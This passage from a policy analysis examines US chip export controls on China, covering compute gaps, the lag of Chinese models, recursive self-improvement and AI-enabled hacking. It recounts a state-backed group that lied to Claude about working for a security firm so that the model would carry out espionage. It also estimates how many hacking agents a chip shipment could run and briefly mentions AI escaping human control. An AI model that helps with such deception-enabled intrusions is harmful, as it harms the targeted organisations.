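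The argument over the H200 is so fierce because of this gap. If most of the 879,000 chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 were H200s, they would provide about as much compute as all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that a larger sale, of three million H200s in 2026, would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until at least 2028.

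Chinese scientists have spoken openly about the shortage of AI chips. At a meeting held by Tsinghua University in January 2026, Alibaba's leading AI scientist said there was at most a 20 per cent chance that the world's top AI company would be Chinese within five years, mainly because of the lack of compute. Another Chinese scientist said that the gap with the United States "might even be widening". Pottinger, who supports the controls, quoted these remarks to Congress, and people whose employers want to import chips have some reason to stress how badly they need them. Huawei's decisions are harder to discount. In September it shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

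### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates of how far Chinese AI trails American AI in 2026 range from almost nothing to nine months, and they have both risen and fallen. In April the US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. The gap then seemed to close quickly. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a 6 per cent performance gap in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year.

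In July the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked only the two newest American models higher, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the six-to-twelve-month lead American policymakers had relied on might have collapsed. Estimates from the autumn were only slightly more cautious. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported a Mozilla estimate of four months. In October *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record.

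In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a lag of up to nine months. On 8 December, no Chinese model was in Artificial Analysis's top ten. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. On the new set of tests that Artificial Analysis adopted in October, the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in a little over a month, as the top American score rose by seven points and the top Chinese score by one. Huxiu contrasts the 18-point gap with one of only four points in January, but this comparison is misleading because the January scores came from the older tests.

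Timing explains some of this movement. Moonshot had just released its model when commentators declared the race level, and the December ranking followed new releases from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The choice of tests matters more, because developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The new Artificial Analysis index gives more weight to unpublished material and to long tasks that a model must complete alone. In its test of independent scientific research, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63 per cent and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13 per cent.

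CAISI found something similar with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Zhipu placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but it did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on software problems that CAISI wrote itself. CAISI has a stake in the results because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls. But results from Artificial Analysis, a private company, point the same way. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 was also far behind the best American models at hacking. Chinese developers probably caught up a good deal in the first half of 2026, but less than the headlines suggested, and least on the long, unfamiliar tasks that would matter most to a military or a research laboratory.

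### Doing more with fewer chips

Even nine months is less than the gap in compute might suggest. If Chinese companies have 14 per cent of the world's compute, everyone else has about six times as much. If the stock of compute triples every year, a sixfold gap equals about 20 months of growth. Chinese developers have evidently found ways to make up for part of the shortage.

One way is to build models that use only a small part of themselves at a time. LongCat 2.0, from the delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters, but it uses an average of 48 billion for each token, the word or piece of a word that a model processes in one step. A standard estimate of the arithmetic needed for training is

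**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

Meituan trained LongCat on about 35 trillion tokens, which took roughly 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or 1.0 × 10²⁵, operations. It would have taken 33 times as many if every parameter had been active all the time. Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3, a far better model, took only a little over twice as many operations as LongCat.

Developers can also copy a stronger model by training their own on its answers. This technique, called distillation, saves them much of the work of learning how to produce such answers themselves. Huxiu says Chinese AI has depended on two things, Nvidia's chips and distillation from American models, and that American companies are now trying to prevent distillation.

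Huawei's chips have also become useful, especially for inference. DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Cunningham calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about three times as fast as the best version of the Ascend 950 at serving users, and eight to ten times as fast at training.

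Training on Chinese chips is possible but slow. Meituan says it trained LongCat on more than 50,000 of them. Cunningham found the account technically plausible, though outsiders cannot verify it, and the finished model is only about as good as the cheaper American ones. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Part of the reason is the software for Chinese chips, which Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes as unstable, badly documented and full of bugs.

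Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of the newest Ascend chips could do the main training run for a model like Kimi K3 in about 49 days, and that the same number of GB300s could do it in about five. That run may be a fifth or less of the total work, because developers first try out many designs on smaller models. A laboratory with slower chips therefore tests fewer ideas, and figures for the main run don't reflect this.

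Cunningham concludes that the controls increasingly affect how Chinese companies design their models and how much they pay, but no longer determine whether they can build them. That seems right for models of mid-2026 quality. But it is a weaker objection to the controls than it sounds, because American developers can use the same efficient methods, many of which Chinese companies publish, with far more chips. Efficiency gains let everyone reach a given level of capability with fewer chips, which helps China stay competitive but does not obviously help it take the lead.

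Compute also determines how widely a country can use the models it has. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but argued that the United States would still benefit from owning many more chips because it could use AI across its economy. China had responded with cheap models, but by December 2026 they were no longer reliably cheap. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Zhipu's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task and scored 42, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 57.

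### If AI speeds up AI research

Supporters of strict controls argue that a lead of even a few months could justify giving up billions of dollars in sales. They say it could become very valuable if AI begins to do most of the work of improving AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement.

Suppose a Chinese laboratory follows the same path as an American one, six months behind. If AI systems that do research then make progress six times faster, the same six-month lag will equal three years of progress at the old pace. The lag itself would probably grow too, because these systems run on chips and need more chips for their experiments.

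There are signs that this has begun. Anthropic's model Claude, under human supervision, led 26 per cent of the company's model development tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Huxiu. At OpenAI, AI agents were doing 5.7 working days of work per researcher per day in October, up from half a day in May. The number of experiments has grown much less, with each active experimenter at OpenAI running 1.68 times as many as in 2025. This may be because experiments need chips, which OpenAI cannot add as easily as agents. If so, compute will become more important as AI labour becomes cheap.

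Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes this disagreement. Anthropic and many supporters of controls think the United States has a short time to use its advantage in compute and could lose it by delaying. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, sees self-improvement as another step in the ordinary development of AI. He and his allies argue that tighter controls would push China towards self-reliance.

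The argument from faster research depends on at least two assumptions that nobody knows to be true. The first is that progress would keep accelerating long enough to open a large gap, instead of slowing for lack of chips, data or time to run experiments. The second is that the leader would do something decisive before the follower caught up, such as securing its own networks or gaining a lasting military advantage. Without such a step, China would simply get the same capabilities six months later.

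The argument also has a safety version. Some people who fear losing control of self-improving AI want American companies to develop it more slowly. Rhodium Group points out that these people think the United States can safely slow down only if China does too, and that they see chip restrictions as a way to slow China without Beijing's agreement. Both versions favour caution about sales now, since a chip sold in 2026 may still be running when it becomes clear whether AI will rapidly improve itself. How much weight that deserves depends on how likely one thinks rapid self-improvement is in the next few years.

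### What would have happened without the controls?

China has less compute than the United States, but the controls are only one possible reason. American technology companies have spent more than $865 billion on AI infrastructure since 2022 and Chinese ones about $67 billion, according to Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?*. The Chinese total leaves out some spending by state-backed companies, and it might have been higher if they could have bought more chips. Still, a gap that large suggests that China would have been behind even without the controls. Beijing has also kept out chips that Washington was willing to sell, and any shortfall from that is not a result of American policy.

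The controls have also always had gaps. Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 for a year, and ChinaTalk estimates that they bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. More than half of the compute in ChinaTalk's total is either smuggled or in other countries. The stockpile of foreign memory let Huawei put off the effects of the December 2024 ban for nearly two years. Judging the controls by the quality of Chinese models in mid-2026 therefore means judging them with these gaps, and before some of the most important restrictions had had their full effect.

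Any estimate of the controls' effect depends heavily on how many chips one assumes Chinese companies would have bought without them. Suppose they had legally bought a tenth of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide, and had not needed to smuggle or rent any. With the 900,000 that Chinese companies made, they would have had about 2.9 million, almost exactly what ChinaTalk thinks they have now. If they had bought a fifth, they would have had 4.9 million, or 75 per cent more than ChinaTalk's estimate.

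The higher figure seems closer to the truth, since Nvidia and AMD applied to sell 3.4 million chips to China within about six months, although exporters may ask for more than they expect to deliver. But the estimate would also have to account for other effects of selling China more chips. Chips and memory are scarce, so American data centres would have received fewer chips, narrowing the gap further. Huawei might have sold fewer chips with Nvidia as a competitor, or made better ones with foreign equipment. Chinese developers might have put less effort into efficiency. The German broadcaster DW (2026) links their preference for cheap, "good enough" open models to the American limits.

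Even a reliable figure for the missing chips would not show how much better Chinese models would have been. If compute triples every year, as assumed earlier, 75 per cent more of it is worth about six months of growth. That does not translate directly into six months of progress in models, because developers also improve them by finding better methods and by copying. The controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by between a few weeks and several months, and nobody can be much more precise, though the delays are probably longest in work that uses the most compute.

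Rhodium Group modelled how much more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms under two policies. With looser controls, in which Chinese firms rent American chips through large American cloud companies, the US advantage would peak in 2027 at seven times as much compute. With strict enforcement against smuggling and renting, and an end to H200 licences, the United States would have 12 times as much that year.

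The size of the American advantage in 2030 depends heavily on how quickly Chinese chip factories expand. If they expand slowly, the advantage is fivefold with looser controls and 17-fold with strict ones. If they expand quickly, it is threefold with looser controls and fivefold with strict ones. Strict controls therefore make much more difference if China struggles to make its own chips.

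## How could limiting chips limit AI-enabled cyber operations?

In AI-enabled cyber operations, AI models do much of the work of spying, theft or sabotage. Chip controls could hold back these operations by delaying Chinese models that are good at hacking, or by limiting how many copies of a model Chinese hackers can run at once. The argument from delay is considerably stronger, because running a finished model takes very few chips compared with training one. Chinese state hackers might therefore have enough AI even if the American lead in compute grew.

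### Four ways to get a model

A state that wants AI for hacking can train its own model, run an open-weight model that somebody else has published, use a foreign company's model over the internet, or steal one.

| Route | Chips the state needs | What a chip control can do |
|---|---|---|
| Train its own model | Ten thousand or more, for months | Delay the model or make it worse, unless its developers rent or smuggle chips |
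| Run an open-weight model | A few dozen for a large model, then more for each extra group of agents | Limit the number of copies, but not access to the model |
| Use a foreign company's model | None of its own | Nothing |
| Steal a model | About as many as for an open-weight model of the same size | Limit the number of copies, but not prevent the theft |

Training needs by far the most computing power. Cunningham's estimates imply that the main training run for Moonshot's Kimi K3 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. The roughly 10,000 H200s that ByteDance received in the summer of 2026, running at a fifth of their top speed, would take two months to complete a run that size. Including the smaller experiments that come first, the whole project would take those chips at least ten months.

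Officials can't easily allow chips for commercial training while forbidding them for hacking, because the same training produces both commercially useful skills and hacking skills. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* points out that Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability caused alarm in April 2026, is a general-purpose language model. A Chinese company that trains and publishes a better programming model also gives the state a better hacking tool, and it can do so without breaking any promise about military users.

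Export controls can limit hackers' use of an open-weight model only by restricting the hardware that runs it. Hackers who use a foreign company's model need only an account and an ordinary computer, because the company supplies the hardware. The company then has to notice the hackers and shut them out.

A thief would not need many chips to run a stolen model. The thief's main obstacle is the developer's security, which chip controls don't improve.

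### How good are AI models at hacking?

The best-known case of AI-enabled espionage involved an American model, Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which told Claude, falsely, that it worked for a cybersecurity firm testing its clients' defences. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work without human help.

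Almost everything known publicly about the campaign comes from Anthropic, and the "80 to 90 per cent" figure depends on how one divides an operation into tasks. But the account shows that a state-backed group found an American model useful enough to accept the risk that Anthropic was watching, even though the group could have privately run an open-weight model that was already available.

Models improved quickly after that. CSIS reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release it to the public, but gave a few large technology companies access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first, according to *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS.

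Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's hacking ability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the model on a range of hacking tests, and no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them. Both skills matter to an attacker, who has to find a flaw and then work out how to break in through it.

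In September, OpenAI said its new model, Astra, had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful cyber functions at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had found better attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

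A little over four months later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had exposed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer "post-quantum" standards were unaffected. They have told the US government about the findings, restricted access to them and kept their methods secret.

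The statement does not mention chips, and nobody outside the two companies and the government can tell how much compute the discoveries took. But the two companies made their discoveries separately, which suggests that a third developer with a similar model could do the same. The companies seem to agree, since they warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". They also said they had tightened security around their most capable models, which makes those models harder to steal.

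### What would a delay be worth?

Chinese models are behind at hacking, but perhaps not by much. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, puts the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, according to *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, a post by Crosley on a personal blog. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

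A lead of a few months can mean a large difference in hacking ability. AISI measures a model by its "time horizon", the length of the hacking tasks it can complete reliably, counted in the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 the institute estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have since beaten that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model four months ahead can handle tasks 1.8 times as long, and one seven months ahead can handle tasks 2.8 times as long. This may be why the British and American government testers described Kimi K3 as far behind at hacking when it was only months behind.

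The gap varies by skill. Crosley writes that Anthropic has reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu, builds complete working exploits about as often as Mythos Preview on one public test. If that holds up outside the test, an ability that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release in April was free to download within months.

Defenders could make good use of extra time. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, because AI was making sophisticated hacking cheaper. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. If a Chinese laboratory finds weaknesses in the older encryption in 2028,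 it will be able to attack fewer systems than if it finds them in January 2027. But a spy agency that has been recording encrypted messages might still be able to read the old ones.

Chip controls might give defenders more time to repair their systems by slowing the training of Chinese models. How much this helps depends on the length of the delay, which has probably been between a few weeks and several months. A delay of several months could matter a great deal in 2027, but a few weeks would hardly help a hospital that takes a year to replace its software.

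### What does more inference compute buy?

The other argument is about running models rather than training them. A hacking agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, choosing an action, reading the result and trying again. Processing more tokens lets it try more actions.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested how much this helps. The institute built two simulated networks. One imitated a company's network, and an attack on it took 32 steps. The other imitated an industrial control system, and an attack took seven. Researchers let seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, attack the networks with different limits on tokens. Performance rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

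**performance ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)**

Here a and b are constants that differ between models. Every tenfold increase in tokens adds b to the score, so going from one million tokens to ten million raises the score as much as going from ten million to 100 million, although the second step uses ten times as many extra tokens. AISI saw no sign that the gains were levelling off.

The formula supports the case for chip controls less than it first seems to. If an attacker has half the compute, and so half the tokens, the score falls by b × log₁₀(2), or about 0.3b, which is less than a third of the gain from a tenfold increase. A control would have to cut the attacker's compute by a factor of ten or more to weaken each attack substantially.

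Other AISI results suggest a closer link with compute. Across its hacking tasks and a set of software tasks from the evaluator METR, AISI found that the compute an agent needs grows in proportion to the time a skilled human would take. A ten-hour job would need about ten times as much compute as a one-hour job. An attacker who wants agents to run long operations from start to finish will therefore need more compute than one who uses them for short tasks.

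How much extra compute helps also depends on the quality of the model. AISI found that newer models gained more from a bigger token allowance than older ones did. Crosley notes that Mythos Preview and other strong models were still improving at 100 million tokens, while weaker ones, including Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2, had stalled. A state with plenty of chips and a mediocre model can run many more attempts, but many of them will get stuck at the same point.

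The attempts themselves are cheap. In July AISI calculated the cost of running an agent for 100 million tokens on its simulated networks. According to Crosley, the cost was about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. A thousand such attempts with GLM-5.2 would cost about $46,000, which any state can afford.

The simulated networks in AISI's tests have no defenders, who are one of the main difficulties in real hacking. An agent can therefore make any number of detectable mistakes without being shut out. On a well-guarded network, early failed attempts might reveal the attacker and cause later ones to fail. In that case, extra compute would help less than the formula suggests.

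### How many agents could a shipment of H200s run?

If agents can do the work of human hackers, chips might set the size of a country's hacking force. A rough calculation can test this. Suppose a hacking unit runs an open-weight model as large as Meituan's LongCat 2.0, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on H200s with 141 gigabytes of memory each. The assumptions are:

- Each parameter takes up one byte, so the model needs 1,600 gigabytes. The unit spreads it over 64 chips, which puts 25 gigabytes on each.
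- Each agent needs 4 gigabytes to hold the text it is working on.
- Each chip serves 20 agents, whose text takes up 80 gigabytes. Together with the chip's share of the model, that makes 105 gigabytes and leaves some room to spare.

To produce one more token for each of its agents, a chip has to read nearly all of those 105 gigabytes. The H200 reads 4,800 gigabytes per second, so this takes about 0.022 seconds, and each agent can write at most 46 tokens per second. If delays and reading new text take up half the time, each agent writes 23 tokens per second, or about 1,000 words a minute, which is fast enough to be useful.

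The number of agents is then 20 times the number of chips. The table's largest shipment, three million H200s, comes from the advocacy group FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), in which the group imagines China buying that many in a single year.

| Shipment | Chips | Agents running at once |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest group in this example | 64 | 1,280 |
| Delivery to ByteDance or Tencent, summer 2026 | About 10,000 | 200,000 |
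| All chips BIS had approved by May 2026, treated as H200s | 879,000 | 17.6 million |
| FDD Action's hypothetical sale | 3 million | 60 million |

The result could easily be wrong by a factor of three or more. If each agent needed 16 gigabytes of memory for its text, a chip could serve only seven. But agents often wait for a program to finish or a website to respond, and more of them could share a chip during those waits. A smaller model would also leave more memory for agents.

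Even so, the calculation suggests that H200 sales do not set the scale of Chinese hacking. The 2025 campaign had about 30 targets. A group that assigned 100 agents to each would need 3,000 agents, which 150 H200s could run. With every chip that BIS had approved by May, the group could assign 100 agents to each of 176,000 targets. No espionage service could choose that many worthwhile targets or read what it stole from them.

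China could also run these operations without any H200s. If each of the roughly 16,000 Huawei chips reportedly allocated to DeepSeek could serve half as many agents as an H200, together they would run about 160,000 agents at once.

The number of chips would matter more for operations that need millions of agents. A state might want to search all widely used software for flaws before anyone else did, or attack hundreds of thousands of small organisations at the same time. With twice as many chips, it could run nearly twice as many searches or attacks. Mass attacks are the easiest to notice, so a state that mainly wants to spy has good reason to avoid them.

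### Can hackers avoid the controls by using American models?

A complete ban on selling chips to China would not have stopped the 2025 campaign, because the hackers used Claude, an American model. A state can use whichever of the four routes is easiest, so blocking one may only lead its hackers to use another.

Supporters can reply that restrictions on chips and on models work better together. A company that runs a model on its own computers can look for suspicious use and ban the people responsible, as Anthropic did in 2025. It can also offer its best hacking models only to trusted customers. If American companies shut Chinese hackers out, those hackers will have to rely on models they can run themselves, and the quality of Chinese models depends partly on chips.

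This argument is reasonable, but it depends on three conditions. American companies must catch hackers who lie about who they are, which Claude failed to do at first, and they must prevent theft. Open-weight models must also stay well behind the restricted ones, and if the result for GLM-5.3 is typical, that may no longer be true for some skills. Chip controls can help only with the last condition, by slowing the Chinese developers who publish most of the strong open-weight models. This would also hinder criminals, who can use those models as easily as any government can.

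### Do defenders need the chips too?

AI can help defenders find and fix software flaws as well as help attackers exploit them. Crosley's title compares cybersecurity to "proof of work", a contest won by whoever puts in more computing effort. If this comparison is right, defenders need a lot of compute, and a control that keeps chips from them makes everyone less safe.

The objection is strongest against broad controls, such as the quotas the Biden administration planned for countries including India and Poland, where banks and hospitals need to check their systems as much as American ones do. It is weaker against controls aimed at China, because some of the chips China does not get will go to data centres elsewhere, where defenders can use them. Those controls would mainly hurt defenders in China and foreigners who rely on Chinese software.

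If security is a contest of computing effort, supporters of controls can argue that an attacker with fewer chips can search less code. But defenders have to look everywhere, because attackers need to find only one way in. Defenders can start earlier, though, since they have their own source code and can test a product before releasing it. It is not clear from the public evidence which of these advantages matters more.

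A lack of chips is probably not what keeps many organisations from fixing security flaws. In their August letter, the companies were most worried about critical infrastructure such as hospitals and water treatment plants. A water company that already has a list of flaws still needs staff to install the repairs, and it may have to keep old equipment running during the work. Access to the best models also matters, and so far American developers have decided who gets it.

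### What do the bills say about cyber operations?

Members of Congress have rarely made hacking a main reason for restricting chips. Of five chip bills they proposed or drafted between 2024 and 2026, only two named cyber operations as a threat, and the sponsors of one later removed that reference.

That bill was the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would let BIS control the use of chips over a network. The version that the House of Representatives passed in September 2024 gave several examples of dangerous use, including training an AI model that could automatically find and exploit flaws in a wide range of targets. It listed this alongside models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction and models that could escape human control. It also added offensive cyber operations to the dangers listed in ECRA's statement of policy. The bill described the connection between compute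 and hacking more exactly than any other chip bill has, and its example concerned training, where chips matter most.

Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a new version without that wording, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), in April 2025. The amended text that the House debated on 12 January 2026 let the commerce secretary decide which uses pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Those uses could still include hacking, and officials could respond to new dangers without waiting for Congress. Four members spoke in the debate, which the Congressional Record reproduces in *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Two talked about military power. Only Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, mentioned cyber attacks, and his examples closely followed the passage that the bill no longer contained.

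The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) refers to hacking only as one item in a list. Before approving a sale, BIS would have to certify that there were enforceable ways to ensure the buyer would not support the "military, intelligence, surveillance, or cyber-enabled capabilities" of a country of concern. The same four items appear in a passage requiring the government to assess the effects of chip sales. The bill doesn't define "cyber-enabled capabilities".

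The sponsors of the AI OVERWATCH Act talked about hacking even less. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025) quotes seven members of Congress. Six mentioned military power, defence or weapons. Only Keith Self of Texas mentioned cyber operations, and he did so after military targeting and mass surveillance. Darin LaHood chairs the House subcommittee that oversees the National Security Agency and cyber matters, but he spoke of biodefence, intelligence and weapon systems.

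The alarm over Mythos in April 2026 did not noticeably change this. In June Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, proposed adding a revised version of his bill to the annual defence bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) lists the same four capabilities, three times instead of two. It also calls for a yearly Pentagon report on how the Chinese military uses AI, without specifically mentioning hacking.

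The other three bills rest on different arguments. The *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, as printed in the Congressional Record, aims to get chips to American customers first. The *Chip Security Act* (2025) addresses smuggling and theft. Its supporters offered a revised version in June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which uses "cybersecurity" to mean protecting the chips themselves from tampering. An April draft of the *SCALE Act* (2026) would tie the limits on chips sold to China to what Chinese factories can make. It would require exporters to certify that their chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons of mass destruction uses, but it does not mention cyber operations.

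Naming hacking separately might make little legal difference, because military and intelligence services carry out or direct much state hacking. A rule that kept chips from those services would already cover many of the people involved. All of these texts also predate the companies' August warning and the December cryptography announcement.

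## What is the case for selling?

Chip controls can hold back Chinese AI only while China lacks a good substitute for American chips. People who favour selling argue that the controls are helping to create one, by giving Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. The best-known advocates are Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser when it opened sales of the H200. (Huang resigned in November 2026 during a personal scandal but was back in the job when he testified to the Senate on 3 December, as Mollman and Feldman reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).)

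According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the White House assumes that it can shape China's technological rise but not stop it, while Congress still believes that refusing to sell can work.

### Would sales keep China dependent?

Sacks argued that the United States would have more leverage over Chinese AI if that AI ran on American chips. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure uses American technology. He added that Americans should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country, so his position allows some limits on sales to China.

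Much of this argument depends on software. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through a platform called CUDA, and they have to adapt code written for it before it will run well on a Huawei chip. Engineers who do that work find bugs, which helps make Huawei's chips easier for the next customer to use. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Huawei's chips suggests that much of this work remained. If DeepSeek could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted, it would have had little commercial reason to try.

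It is less clear what leverage the United States would keep after delivering the chips. An H200 in Beijing keeps working whatever Washington later decides, and so does any model trained on it. Nvidia could still withhold repairs, software updates and newer chips. A ban on newer chips could hurt quickly. If a country's need for compute triples every year, chips that meet all of its needs in 2026 will meet only a third of them in 2027.

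But a ban would push Chinese companies to Huawei, which selling them chips was supposed to prevent. Washington could probably threaten a ban only a few times before the threat stopped working. Nvidia would have a strong reason to lobby against a ban because it would lose its Chinese revenue, so the more China bought, the harder it might be for an American president to stop the sales.

The bigger problem is that Beijing understands the argument too. Khawam writes that Chinese leaders are reluctant to rely on a supply chain that Washington has shown it will use as a weapon, or to pay a 25 per cent tariff to their main rival. This helps explain why Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20 and then rationed the H200. China's push for self-reliance also began long before the controls, with a national investment fund for the chip industry set up in 2014.

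Supporters of sales can reply that Beijing has to ration American chips because Chinese companies want them. Khawam reports that those companies have expressed demand for millions of chips, which is good evidence that they would become dependent if they were free to choose. But they aren't, and the case for selling works only if Beijing tolerates a dependence that American officials have openly described as leverage.

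### Did looser rules win back the market?

Huang says Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). In April 2026 he told a podcast that giving up that market was "a disservice to our country", Technopolis News reported in *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

More recently, the research firm IDC found that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, and had 34 per cent of the market. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000, and had 28 per cent. Nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers that IDC follows increased their shipments, according to a summary by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026).

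These numbers imply that Nvidia shipped about 1.2 million chips in the first half of 2025, roughly four times as many as Huawei. Nvidia still led after more than two years of controls, largely because it could sell chips designed to stay below the limits. A year later, its lead had shrunk to about 20 per cent. In between, Washington tightened its rules and then loosened them, while Beijing discouraged purchases.

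The fall continued after the rules were loosened, which counts against the idea that Washington can win back the market just by allowing sales. But very few H200s reached China during those six months, so the fall doesn't show that open trade would fail. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) blames American restrictions, Beijing's promotion of local chips and its requirement that companies get imports approved. The IDC figures can't show how much each cause contributed.

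They are also a poor guide to computing power. IDC did not say which Nvidia products it had counted, and an H20 is far slower than an H200. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, found that Chinese chips had taken more than half of the Chinese market by July, but developers still preferred Nvidia's for training the most advanced models. Some analysts expect Chinese chips to take as much as 90 per cent of the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

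### Would sales hurt Huawei?

Huawei could not make enough chips to meet Chinese demand in 2026, so if Alibaba had bought 75,000 H200s from Nvidia, Huawei could probably have sold its chips to someone else. In a normal market, Huawei would have lost those sales. Competition might still have forced Huawei to cut its prices, leaving it less money for research, but China would have had more compute in total.

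David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, defends the controls by pointing to the production gap. By his figures, Huawei will make at most the equivalent of 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026. He argues that this is too few for Huawei to replace Nvidia soon, however many customers turn to it because of the controls.

The argument for selling is stronger over a longer period. *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila, concludes that refusing to sell technology may mainly split the world market and speed up the search for alternatives, and that the restricted countries could end up stronger. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, argues that this has already begun in China, where companies have also learned to make progress with less hardware. It concedes that the controls gave the United States more time.

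The controls gave Huawei large customers with a strong reason to make its chips work, which subsidies could not easily have bought. The controls have therefore probably sped up the development of Chinese chips. Nobody knows by how much, because Beijing would have supported the industry anyway, and the separate controls on factory equipment have slowed it down. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. He would keep targeted restrictions and invest more in American innovation, which is compatible with refusing to sell the H200.

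### How much money is at stake?

Huang has said that the controls force Nvidia to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei. Sales of the H200 in China have been far smaller. Nvidia said in August 2026 that they made up less than 1 per cent of its $89 billion data-centre revenue, according to 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026).

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Chinese market for AI chips, according to Huang | $50 billion |
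| The 879,000 chips BIS had approved by May 2026, at an assumed $25,000 each | About $22 billion |
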